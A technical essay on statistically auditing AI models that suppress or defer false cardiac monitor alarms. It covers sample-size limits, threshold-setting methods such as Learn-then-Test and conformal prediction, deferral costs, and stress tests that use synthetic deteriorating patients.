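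This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two alarms. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 300 runs from 0.08% to 2.4%. Across 7,000 alarms, that is between 6 and 167 missed true alarms, which puts the model's sensitivity between 88% and 99.5%. The model could be missing as few as one in 200 true alarms or as many as one in eight.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge one false alarm in 200 to be true, they will make one or two such errors in a sample of 300, about as many as the missed alarms they found. A second expert should check every apparent miss. It also helps to mix in retained alarms without telling reviewers which are which, so that they don't expect every recording to be false.

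The sample gives even less information about critical alarms. At UCSF, 12 of 168 true VT alarms were life-threatening. If the proportion were the same here, about three of the 47 missed alarms would be life-threatening, and the sample would have an 88% chance of containing none of them. An audit of this size can detect a model that often suppresses true alarms, but if the model suppresses only a few life-threatening ones, the audit will usually find none of them.

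The same method works for alarms that the model ranked low, but reviewers have to judge how soon a nurse should have come, since a true alarm may have been correctly ranked low.

### When an audit finds nothing

If the experts had found no true alarms among the 300, the estimate would be zero missed alarms and a sensitivity of 100%, which would be far too optimistic. If a share r of all suppressed alarms is true, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A sample with no true alarms is therefore still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

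If an audit of 300 suppressed alarms finds no critical ones, the upper confidence limit on the proportion that are critical is 1%. That would be 70 of the 7,000 suppressed alarms, so sensitivity could still be as low as 94.5%.

To show that sensitivity is at least 99%, the hospital would have to show that no more than 12 of the 7,000 alarms (0.17%) were misses. By the rule of three, this takes about 1,750 reviews without a single miss. If two experts each spent a minute on every sampled alarm, the review would take 58 hours of their combined time. A model with exactly 12 misses would almost certainly fail, because a sample of a quarter of the list would contain about three of them. Only a model with sensitivity well above 99% is likely to pass.

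### Several alarms from one patient

One patient can produce hundreds of alarms with the same cause. In the UCSF database, 17 of the 858 patients with possible VT accounted for 72% of the events. If an audit found two missed alarms and both came from the same patient with an unusual heartbeat, the two errors would not be independent and would reveal only one weakness.

A random draw from the complete list still gives a valid interval for those 7,000 alarms, however they are spread among patients. But the hospital usually wants to know how the model will perform on next month's patients. It may also save time by choosing a few patients and reviewing several alarms from each. In either case, 300 alarms provide less information than 300 independent alarms would.

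A common formula divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of alarms per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's alarms are. At ρ = 0, they are no more alike than alarms from different patients, and at ρ = 1 the model treats them all the same way. With five alarms from each of 60 patients and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 300 alarms count as about 100 independent ones. If the audit finds no misses, by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 210 missed alarms in 7,000 and a sensitivity as low as 85%.

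VTaC includes at most five alarms per recording, which stops a few patients from dominating the collection. The recordings held 7.8 VT alarms each on average, but the experts labelled only 2.4, and patients with the most alarms lost the largest share. Error rates on a ward where one patient produces half the alarms could therefore be quite different from those measured on VTaC. Some repetition remains despite the limit, since Syed and Yasaei count 2.23 alarms per recording in the final collection.

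### Sampling where misses are likely

A hospital can learn more from 300 reviews if it has some idea where the errors are. It might separate the 7,000 suppressed alarms into 1,000 doubtful ones, with a p just below the threshold or no working pulse sensor, and 6,000 that the model classified as false with high confidence. Say that 40 of the doubtful alarms and 7 of the others were true.

A simple random sample would include only about 43 doubtful alarms. If the experts instead review 150 from each group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 33 to 23. A simple random sample would need about 600 reviews to be as precise.

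The results need weights because the experts reviewed a larger fraction of the doubtful group. Each missed alarm in the doubtful group stands for 1,000 / 150, or 6.7, and each one in the confident group stands for 6,000 / 150, or 40. A typical audit would find six missed alarms in the doubtful group and none in the confident group, which gives the correct estimate of 40 for the doubtful group. An auditor who forgot the weights would multiply 6 / 300 by 7,000 and report 140.

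The extra precision comes with a less precise estimate for the confident group. With no misses in 150 reviews, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the miss rate in that group, or 120 missed alarms. A simple random sample would have included about 257 alarms from the group and, if it also found no misses, would have lowered the limit to about 70. An audit that reviewed only doubtful alarms would never find a confident error like the asystole that Ramachandran's model missed.

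*Implantable cardiac monitors* gives a real example of weighting, in a test of an AI filter that removes false detections made by heart monitors implanted under the skin. The filter rejected 15 of the 708 arrhythmias that a panel of three had confirmed, or 2.1%. It did worst on atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, rejecting 5 of 114, or 4.4%. Atrial fibrillation made up 16% of the confirmed arrhythmias but 36% of all recordings, so weighting each type by its share of the full data raised the estimated share of arrhythmias rejected to 2.56%.

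The filter rejected none of the 85 confirmed pauses in the heartbeat, but by the rule of three, the true loss rate for pauses could still be as high as 3.5%. Of the 15 patients who had recordings wrongly rejected, 12 could still be diagnosed because the filter let through another episode of the same arrhythmia, either earlier or within the next three days. That may be soon enough for a slow-moving condition, but a patient in sustained VT cannot wait for a second episode.

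### An audit of 14,606 home recordings

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) used sampling on a much larger scale in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*. They took recordings from 14,606 US patients who had worn a heart monitor for 14 days on average. Certified technicians had already analysed each recording beat by beat as part of normal care, with help from an older algorithm. The researchers then ran an AI model, DeepRhythmAI, on the same recordings to see whether it could replace the technicians.

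Software searched the recordings in random order for events that the AI, the technicians or both had marked. It took at most one 34-second strip per patient for each type of arrhythmia and each method. The final sample had 5,235 strips, including some of normal rhythm and noise so that reviewers could not assume every strip showed an arrhythmia. Seventeen panels of three physicians labelled the strips without knowing why the software had chosen them. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all the patients.

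| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, technicians | Detections that were true, AI | Detections that were true, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT, 10 seconds or longer | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Asystole, 3.5 seconds or longer | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Fast upper-chamber rhythm, 30 seconds or longer | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
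| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or longer | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The AI missed a diagnosis in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians, but it raised more false detections, 12 per 1,000 days of recording against 5. Per 1,000 patients, the AI correctly found ventricular tachycardia (VT) in about 7 and wrongly reported it in about 18, while the technicians correctly found it in about 5 and wrongly reported it in about 2. A physician using the AI would therefore have to reject roughly eight extra false reports for each additional patient it correctly found to have VT, which may well be justified because VT can be fatal.

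The headline sensitivity of 98.6% includes arrhythmias that are not emergencies. Johnson and colleagues call all five arrhythmias critical, but atrial fibrillation, which seldom needs an immediate response, supplied more than half of the AI's correct detections. They also counted a miss only if the AI detected no episode of an arrhythmia in the whole recording. If the AI overlooked VT on day 2 and found it on day 9, the patient counted as correctly diagnosed. This suits a report that a physician reads after the monitoring ends, but in an alarm system the same patient would have waited a week for help.

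Three of the study's authors worked for Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes both the monitor and the AI, and a fourth used to. Company staff wrote the software that selected the strips, and one of them helped run the statistical analysis. Johnson, the principal investigator, receives consulting fees from the company but designed the study before the payments began. The steering committee included no company employees, and the panels did not know where each strip came from, which limits any bias in their labels. An outside team should still repeat the selection and the analysis, because an error in either could change the results even if every panel judged correctly.

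The largest uncertainty is how many arrhythmias both the AI and the technicians missed. The study could count a miss only if the other method had found the arrhythmia. Out of every 1,000 arrhythmias found by at least one method, the AI missed 14 and the technicians missed 197, so both found 789. If the misses were independent, both methods would have missed about 3 to 4 more (14 × 197 / 789). But a noisy recording or a very faint signal can make both miss the same arrhythmia, so the real number is probably higher.

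If 50 arrhythmias had escaped both the AI and the technicians, the AI's sensitivity would fall to 94% and the technicians' to 76%. Johnson and colleagues are right that the AI would remain ahead, but the technicians would have missed about 4 times as many arrhythmias as the AI, instead of 14 times as many.

Finding arrhythmias that both methods missed would require experts to search recordings in which neither method had marked anything. Checking random 34-second strips would help little, because the recordings contain more than 500 million of them. Experts would have to read whole recordings from randomly chosen patients. To show that fewer than 3.2 in 1,000 of these patients had a missed arrhythmia, they would need to read about 940 recordings, each around two weeks long, without finding one.

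## Setting a suppression threshold with a statistical guarantee

A hospital can choose a suppression threshold with the same arithmetic that an audit uses to measure the harm from an existing one. It sets a limit on the share of suppressed alarms that may be true, tests candidate thresholds on labelled alarms, and rejects any threshold that the data cannot show to be within the limit. Syed and Yasaei did this on VTaC, mainly with a limit, which they call a budget, of 5% on unsafe-suppression risk.

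### Testing a list of policies

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method of the same name works with any trained model, however good or bad, because it changes only how people use the model's output.

Syed and Yasaei first fixed a list of policies. In the simpler version, the 59 policies differ only in the lower of the system's two thresholds, which determines which alarms the system suppresses and ranges from 0.0005 to 0.40. The team later set the upper threshold, which separates deferred alarms from retained ones, without a guarantee. A longer list pairs each lower threshold with 15 minimum values of the signal-reliability score, making 885 policies.

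They then applied every policy to a calibration set of about 1,600 labelled alarms that the network had not seen in training. If one policy suppresses 200 of these alarms and 4 of those turn out to be true alarms, the observed risk is 2%, but the real risk could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the highest risk at which 4 or fewer true alarms would still appear among 200 suppressed alarms 5% of the time. Here the bound is 4.5%, so the policy would meet a 5% risk budget if it were the only one tested.

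The same result, 4 in 200, fails when the list has 59 policies. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, so 59 independent tests of unsafe policies would have up to a 95% chance of passing at least one. The real chance is lower because the policies overlap, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of policies, which allows each test at most a 0.085% chance of passing an unsafe policy. This raises the upper bound for 4 in 200 to 7.3%.

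Syed and Yasaei chose the passing policy that suppressed the most false alarms. They could use the same calibration alarms to choose it because the correction covers every policy on the list. If no policy passes, the system suppresses no alarms. If many hospitals repeated the procedure with fresh samples of similar alarms, at most about one in 20 would choose a policy whose real risk was over budget.

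### The price of a long list

A policy that suppressed n alarms, none of them true, passes when (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / m, where b is the budget and m is the number of policies on the list. The third column of the table uses this formula with a 5% budget. The last column gives the largest number of true alarms that a policy could have among 500 suppressed alarms and still pass.

| Policies on the list | Chance of error allowed per policy | Suppressed alarms needed if none was true | True alarms allowed among 500 suppressed |
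|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 16 |
| 59 | 0.085% | 138 | 10 |
| 885 | 0.0056% | 191 | 8 |

Expanding the list from 59 policies to 885 raises the minimum by only 53 alarms, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. But a policy that suppresses 500 alarms, 9 of them true, would pass on the shorter list and fail on the longer one.

The choice of bound matters more than the length of the list. The clean-sample formula in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows that a single policy would need 600 clean suppressed alarms under Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, but only 59 under the exact binomial bound.

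Learn-then-Test can also avoid the correction by testing the policies in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first failure. This did not work for alarms when Syed and Yasaei started from the lowest threshold. In 15 of 18 runs that threshold suppressed no alarms, so the upper bound on its risk was 100% and testing stopped there. They did not try starting from the highest threshold at the full 5% level.

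A hospital that can keep labelling alarms could also use adaptive Learn-then-Test, which tests policies in rounds and can drop poor ones early (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026). Its benefit is that it needs fewer new labels, so it does not help a team with one fixed set of recordings.

### Results on VTaC

Syed and Yasaei first ran the method on the official test set of 482 alarms, training the network three times. In a second setting, they pooled all 5,037 alarms, split them five ways and trained three networks on each split, for 15 runs. The table shows the results for a 5% budget, counting a run with no passing policy as suppressing no alarms.

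| Setting | Policies on the list | Runs in which a policy passed | False alarms suppressed | True alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test set | 59 | 3 of 3 | 74.8% | 1.5% |
| Official test set | 885 | 3 of 3 | 70.4% | 1.5% |
| Pooled data | 59 | 14 of 15 | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| Pooled data | 885 | 11 of 15 | 37.7% | 2.3% |

On the official test set, the three networks with the shorter list suppressed between 256 and 265 alarms each, of which one, two or three were true. With the threshold that gave the best Challenge Score, the same networks had suppressed about 4 of the 137 true alarms, so the guaranteed threshold roughly halved that number. It also left about 24 more false alarms unsuppressed. An estimate based on two misses in 137 is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the share of true alarms lost runs from 0.2% to 5.2%.

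The 885-policy list did worse because the reliability score added candidates without adding better policies. The score also brought no benefit in the earlier tests on damaged recordings.

With a 2% budget, no policy passed in any of the 15 pooled runs, and a policy passed in only one of the three official runs. With 59 policies, one that suppresses 500 alarms can meet this budget only if at most one of those alarms is true. Syed and Yasaei project that the official setting would need about 2,000 calibration alarms to pass reliably with the shorter list, and the pooled setting more than 8,000. Better labels might also be necessary. If two annotators independently make mistakes at the rate estimated earlier, 1.4% of VTaC's labels are wrong, which is close to the 2% budget.

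The team also tried a stricter version, choosing a policy on half of the calibration alarms and testing it on the other half. With a 5% budget, the 885-policy list passed in only 1 of 15 pooled runs. Lists of probability thresholds alone did better, passing in 7 runs with 30 thresholds and in 6 runs with 59. A list of three thresholds passed once, probably because it seldom contained a good threshold.

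For each run, Syed and Yasaei then picked the list whose best passing policy suppressed the most false alarms on the first half, and tested that policy on the second half. This raised the number of passes to 8 of 15. The second test remains valid because it covers only one policy and uses alarms that were not used to choose it.

The gain from 1 to 8 passing runs mostly reflects how poorly the 885-policy list performed, since the adaptive rule beat the best fixed list by only one run. The team devised the rule after seeing the long list fail, and with a 10% budget it passed in 10 runs, while several fixed lists passed in 12. In a split design, the guarantee depends only on the second test, so a hospital could drop the Bonferroni correction on the first half and still have a valid guarantee, though it would risk choosing a policy that fails the second test.

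### A low risk can hide a large loss

The budget limits unsafe-suppression risk, but a clinician is more likely to ask about true-alarm loss, which can be much larger. A simple formula links the two:

true-alarm loss = unsafe-suppression risk × (alarms suppressed / true alarms)

In the pooled runs with the 885-policy list and a 10% budget, the system suppressed 10,138 alarms, of which 690 were true. The unsafe-suppression risk was 6.8%, well within the budget, but the system suppressed 16% of all 4,323 true alarms. With a 5% budget, the same list suppressed 105 true alarms, or 2.4%. The 59-policy list suppressed about 196 at that budget, because its policies passed more often and suppressed more alarms overall. Syed and Yasaei recommend reading their results at the 5% budget for this reason.

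Even a 5% budget gives little protection when true alarms are rare. At UCSF, 97% of ventricular bradycardia alarms were false. A policy that silenced all of these alarms would have an unsafe-suppression risk of 3% and a true-alarm loss of 100%. With enough calibration alarms, it would pass a 5% budget, and the selection rule would select it because no other policy could suppress more false alarms. A hospital should therefore limit true-alarm loss, either in addition to this budget or in place of it.

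### Comparison with simpler methods

Many developers choose the highest threshold whose observed risk on the calibration alarms is within budget. Syed and Yasaei compared this with three other methods, using the same 59 thresholds and a 5% budget in the 15 pooled runs.

| Method | Runs that produced a policy | Of those, runs within budget on new alarms | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
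| Observed risk | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound without correction | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
| Split conformal | 15 | 15 | 68.3% |
| Learn-then-Test | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

Choosing the threshold by observed risk exceeded the budget in two thirds of the runs, because the highest threshold that meets the budget in the sample often does so by chance. Zhou and Wang found the same in other fields. On simulated data with a 5% budget, this method exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials, and on recordings of faulty machines and AI-generated images it did so in up to 68%. With the stronger official VTaC model, all four methods stayed within a 5% budget.

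Split conformal prediction suppressed more false alarms than Learn-then-Test and stayed within budget, but it limits a different quantity, the true-alarm loss. It uses only the n true alarms in the calibration set. When the next true alarm is ranked with them by p, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. If a threshold suppresses k of the n calibration alarms, the chance that it will suppress the next true alarm is therefore at most (k + 1) / (n + 1). The method picks the highest threshold that keeps this fraction within the target.

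On VTaC, a true-alarm loss of 5% happened to correspond to an unsafe-suppression risk of about 3%, so the conformal runs also met the limit on unsafe suppression. With both limits set at 2%, only 8 of the 15 runs did.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to other kinds of error, provided that making the system more cautious never increases the error. True-alarm loss meets this condition because lowering the threshold never suppresses more true alarms. Unsafe-suppression risk does not meet it, because the risk can rise as the threshold falls. For example, a high threshold might suppress 200 alarms, of which 4 are true, and a lower one 10 alarms, of which 1 is true, so lowering the threshold raises the risk from 2% to 10%. The paper also proves that without the condition, the error can exceed its target by almost any amount.

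### Limiting true-alarm loss with confidence

Conformal limits hold on average over many calibration samples, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence. A calibration set of 1,555 VTaC alarms contains about 445 true ones, and for a 5% target the conformal rule would allow the threshold to suppress 21 of them. The share of future true alarms suppressed would then usually lie between 3% and 7%, and it would exceed 5% at nearly half of the hospitals that followed the rule.

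A stricter rule, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, gives 95% confidence that the miss rate stays within its limit. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which limits how often camera-based alarms miss fires, cites this algorithm. It ranks the true events by score and sets the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. With 445 true VT alarms, the threshold could suppress 14 instead of 21. The rule needs no Bonferroni correction because the loss always rises with the threshold and there is only one cut-off to find.

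This seems the better guarantee for triage because it directly addresses the clinician's question and does not depend on the number of false alarms. But it needs many labelled true alarms. To limit the loss to 1% of true alarms, the hospital would need at least 299 labelled examples and a threshold that suppressed none of them.

Life-threatening alarms are the hardest case because they are rare. To show that a model loses fewer than 5% of them, a hospital needs at least 59 labelled examples, and the model must retain all of them. UCSF found 12 life-threatening alarms among 3,861 VT alarms in a month. At that rate, it would have had to label about 19,000 alarms, or five months' worth, to collect 59.

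### When the guarantee fails

The binomial bound assumes that suppressed alarms are independent, but VTaC averages 2.23 alarms per recording, and alarms from one patient tend to be alike. A policy from the 59-policy list that suppressed 138 alarms, none of them true, would just meet a 5% risk budget. If those alarms came from 62 recordings and all alarms in a recording behaved identically, they would count as only 62 independent alarms, and the upper bound on risk would rise to 10.8%.

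Syed and Yasaei checked for this by resampling whole recordings 2,000 times, and no decision changed. As they acknowledge, the check is weak where it matters most. If a policy suppressed no true alarms in the calibration set, it suppresses none in any resample, so the estimated risk is always zero. 2,000 resamples are also too few to measure a chance of 0.0056%. A hospital could avoid the problem by calibrating on one randomly chosen alarm per patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops conformal methods for grouped data, such as repeated measurements. These methods allow measurements within a group to be alike, but they require both the groups and the measurements within each group to be interchangeable.

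The guarantee also assumes that future alarms resemble the calibration alarms, so even an improvement in care can invalidate it. Suppose a hospital's policy suppresses 4.5% of true alarms and 57% of false ones, and 29% of alarms are true. The unsafe-suppression risk is about 3%. Nurses then start changing electrodes daily, which prevents so many false alarms that half of the remaining alarms are true. The risk rises to about 7%, above a 5% budget, although the model is unchanged and the policy still suppresses the same shares of true and false alarms.

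New kinds of patient or equipment can do more damage to the guarantee. Zhou and Wang calibrated detectors on some groups and used them on others. In simulations, rules with a valid guarantee exceeded their budget in up to 30% of trials, when at most 10% should have failed. In the machine recordings, almost all failures involved one type of machine, the valve, whose faults were hardest to hear. Using the strictest threshold that any calibration group required nearly eliminated the failures, but in one simulation it cut the share of cases the system could decide from 62% to 2%. A monitor brand missing from the calibration data could cause the same failures in a hospital.

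An average guarantee also does not protect every group of patients, as the higher risk among VTaC patients without a working pulse sensor showed. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no useful method can guarantee accuracy for every possible type of patient without further assumptions. A hospital can set a separate limit for a group it names in advance, but it needs enough alarms from that group. Patients without a pulse signal account for 6% of VTaC alarms, or about 93 in a calibration set of 1,555. The model suppressed about 23% of such alarms, which would give about 21 suppressed alarms, but even a single policy needs 59. Until more data are available, the safer choice is never to suppress alarms from these patients, which would add little noise because the group is small.

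### The cost of deferral

A deferred alarm doesn't count as suppressed, so a policy can meet its budget by deferring more alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens to the deferred alarms. In Syed and Yasaei's study, "defer" is only a label on a recording, and a true alarm that a reviewer reads an hour late would count as safe.

They do not report how many alarms the guaranteed policies deferred, but their other figures allow an estimate. Policies chosen by observed risk retained roughly a third of all alarms in the pooled runs. The 59-policy list with a 5% budget suppressed about 42%. If it also retained about a third, it deferred about a quarter.

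A reviewer could manage the deferred alarms if the system deferred a quarter of VT alarms and no others. UCSF's 77 intensive care beds produced about 125 VT alarms a day, so the reviewer would receive 31, or one every 46 minutes on average. The expense would come from keeping somebody ready at every hour to read each one within seconds. If the system deferred a quarter of all UCSF's audible alarms, the reviewer would receive more than two a minute, and a queue would build up quickly.

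A fixed threshold does not account for that queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the penalty for deferring a case as a function of the number already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also lets the reviewer's accuracy change with accumulated work and caps the workload. Neither approach solves the problem for critical alarms. If a system stops deferring when reviewers are busy, it must keep the alarm active to stay safe, and the nurses may be just as busy.

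A deferred alarm might wait minutes if staff saw it as less urgent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed top-level alarms after a median of 11 seconds and second-level alarms after a median of 132 seconds. A quarter of the second-level alarms waited more than 14 minutes. A deferred VT alarm therefore needs a time limit. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* suggests that if nobody at the central station acknowledges a critical alarm within 30 seconds, it should go automatically to the patient's nurse, then to a second nurse, the charge nurse and finally the rapid response team.

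Deferral can also change what the reviewer decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases of acute breathing failure. An AI model gave its opinion on three possible causes, and for one group it replaced the opinions likely to be wrong with a message that it deferred to the clinician. Where the AI's opinion was likely to be wrong, clinicians working without AI failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. Clinicians failed 42% of the time when the AI deferred and 41% of the time when it showed them a wrong answer.

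These clinicians had confirmed in writing that a deferral did not mean the condition was absent. Some may still have read it that way, or the causes the AI did name may have drawn their attention. The increase was 13 percentage points among those who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. The effect may be smaller for alarm reviewers because they look at one rhythm rather than three diagnoses. Still, a hospital should measure how often reviewers dismiss true deferred alarms before it assumes that deferring is safe.

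Some systems have no reviewer. COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, sets patients aside as "indeterminate" when their data look unfamiliar. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report that the model did this for about 8% of the time windows from patients with sepsis and 20% of those from other patients. They say it is not obvious how staff should treat these cases differently from low-risk ones.

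*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes the use of COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where nurses received an alert only if the risk score passed a threshold. An indeterminate case gets no score, so it would have looked the same to the nurse as a suppressed alert. COMPOSER reassesses each patient hourly, and in the earlier study only about 1% of patients with sepsis were indeterminate throughout. An hour is far too long to wait for VT, so the system should keep the alarm if no reviewer is available.

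## Stress tests before deployment

A guaranteed threshold is reliable only to the extent that future alarms resemble the calibration data, and ordinary tests on held-out records have the same limitation. Stress tests deliberately change a model's input to see how it responds to dangers that the records seldom contain.

### What a good score can hide

MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from Boston, is a common benchmark for models that predict death in hospital. The benchmark contains 21,139 records, and 13.2% of the patients died, so a test set with 15% of the records has about 420 deaths. If ten of the patients who died had been breathing dangerously slowly, a model that did not react to slow breathing could miss all ten, and its sensitivity would fall by only 2.4 percentage points.

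A model with accurate probabilities can still fail this way. If 5% of patients die and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, its probabilities are right on average, but they don't distinguish the patients who will die from those who won't. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025) reports a similar result for models predicting death after a procedure to open a heart artery. The best-calibrated model had an average probability error below 3 percentage points but identified almost none of the patients who died.

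A shorter list of alarms with a higher share of useful ones can still leave out useful alarms. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), a study funded by the monitoring company Biofourmis, compared alarms for 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. Fixed thresholds produced 132 alarms per 1,000 patient-hours, of which 7.3% were clinically useful. A machine learning system produced 32, of which 18.1% were useful. The machine learning list is much easier to work with, but it contains about 40% fewer useful alarms. Multiplying the figures gives about 5.8 per 1,000 patient-hours, compared with 9.6 for fixed thresholds. The share of events missed may be smaller, because several alarms can concern the same event.

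### Test patients with dangerous vital signs

Researchers can create test cases for conditions that a test set lacks. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, did this for models that use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict death. They started with five real patients from the MIMIC-III database who had survived and whose vital signs were healthy. For each test case, they replaced one or more signs with abnormal values for the whole 48 hours, with some random variation from hour to hour, and left the rest of the data unchanged. This produced 7,075 cases with one changed sign, 42,500 with two and 126,950 with six. Another 970 cases varied the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness by eye, speech and movement responses.

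Gradient ascent produced twelve further cases. This method adjusts a patient's data step by step in the direction that raises a trained network's loss fastest, while the network stays unchanged. The three starting patients had survived, so a higher loss meant a higher predicted risk of death. The network was an LSTM, which processes the record hour by hour. The method changed the signs to which the LSTM was most sensitive, so these cases were probably easier for the LSTM than for other models.

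The team also inspected the network itself with neural activation maps, which show how strongly each unit in the LSTM responds as one vital sign changes. Most units hardly responded to blood glucose or diastolic blood pressure, so the network could not have used those signs well in its predictions.

Pias and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III and on eICU, a similar collection from many hospitals. They tested logistic regression, the LSTM, a channel-wise LSTM that processes each sign separately before combining them, a transformer and three methods based on decision trees. The table shows the share of dangerous cases that three of the MIMIC-III models recognised.

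| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several signs in a dangerous range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Signs worsening over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM reacted to fast breathing, low temperature, and high or low systolic pressure. It missed low oxygen, slow breathing, high temperature and abnormal glucose. The channel-wise LSTM missed these too, and fast breathing raised its average predicted risk to only 0.05, below the alert threshold of 0.22. Logistic regression responded best to low oxygen, but it could recognise only one end of the range for each sign, because a linear formula cannot treat both very slow and very fast breathing as dangerous. The transformer was more responsive than the LSTM but still missed slow breathing and high temperature. Giving deaths more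 weight in training, or adding artificial death cases, helped little.

The team found similar gaps in models trained on US registry data to predict five-year cancer survival. A breast cancer network raised no alert at any tumour size when only tumour size was varied. It raised an alert in at least 90% of cases when tumour size, lymph nodes and cancer grade were all severe.

### What the 66% counts

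The study became known for finding that models failed to recognise 66% of "injuries". The abstract gives this figure, but the main text does not show how it was calculated. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reports that the models recognised 34% on average. The six percentages in the table average 36.5% recognised, or 63.5% missed, so the 66% is probably a similar average over models and types of test. Most of the cases it covers would be abnormal vital signs rather than injuries in the usual sense.

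Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* states that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if hospitals used current models. That figure does not describe real patients. The researchers chose the mix of cases, and a different mix would have given a different percentage. The lists of conditions the models missed are more useful than the 66% average.

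Some of the synthetic patients are also implausible. A person whose oxygen stays critically low for two days would rarely have a normal heart rate and normal breathing throughout. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the team labelled the rest from published healthy ranges. On a standard measure of distance between datasets, the cases with several changed vital signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set.

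Pias and colleagues concede that this distance partly explains the poor results, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because real patients could have the same conditions. Their argument is convincing for very slow breathing, which can occur alone after an opioid overdose, but less so for the strangest combinations. A hospital repeating the test should start from many more patients and have clinicians discard impossible cases first.

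Another objection is that a mortality model is not an alarm model. Most patients with fast breathing survive because staff treat them, so a predicted risk of 5% may be accurate even though the patient needs help at once. Pias and colleagues hold that a mortality model should warn physicians about deteriorating patients, and by that standard a low score for such a patient is a failure whether or not the patient survives. Their results therefore matter for hospitals that use such scores as warnings, but they do not show how often an ECG waveform classifier would miss VT. The same method could be used to test one.

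### Directional tests

In the study, when six vital signs were all dangerously high, logistic regression gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy patient from which the case was made. This result does not depend on a threshold or on the outcome label. The channel-wise LSTM made a similar error with brain injuries, giving a risk of 0.01 to a patient with no movement response and 0.58 to an otherwise identical patient with some movement.

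A directional test checks whether a model lowers an alarm's priority when a patient's signs get worse. If x is a recording and x′ is the same recording with one sign made worse, the model's priority score s should satisfy s(x′) ≥ s(x). The test doesn't require knowing the correct score, so a hospital can run it on thousands of unlabelled recordings.

Suppose a monitor raises a low-oxygen alarm at 89% saturation. A tester copies the recording and lowers the saturation in steps, keeping the pulse wave clean and everything else unchanged. An invented triage model gives these probabilities that the alarm is true:

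| Oxygen saturation | 89% | 87% | 85% | 82% | 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 1/6, the model retains the alarm at 89% saturation but suppresses it at 78%, when the patient is in far more danger. This could happen if most of the very low readings in the training data came from slipped sensors. A test on held-out records might not reveal the problem, since true readings that low are rare. One remedy is a fixed rule that retains every alarm below a certain saturation if the pulse wave is clean. Pias and colleagues similarly suggest using rules to identify obvious danger before the model makes its prediction.

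A good model can also fail this rule. Suppose an ECG has been flat for four seconds while the arterial line shows a normal pulse of 80 a minute. The tester makes the ECG worse by extending the flat stretch to ten seconds but leaves the arterial signal unchanged. The recording now shows about 13 normal pulses during the supposed standstill instead of five. This makes it more certain that an electrode has detached, so p should fall. To test the model's response to a longer standstill, the tester must also remove the pulses.

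A better test therefore changes the patient's condition, and every signal related to it, rather than a single channel. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this. The tester specifies which inputs can change, which combinations are possible and what further effects each change may have. Software then draws random variations that obey these rules and estimates how often the model's output changes as it should.

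Their medical example is a score that the UK introduced in 2018 to match donated livers to patients. When a patient develops cancer, the score can predict that they will survive longer without a transplant, which makes their need appear smaller. The score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, and nothing ensures that their predictions are consistent. Cheon and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, gave each one cancer and flagged this error in 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60.

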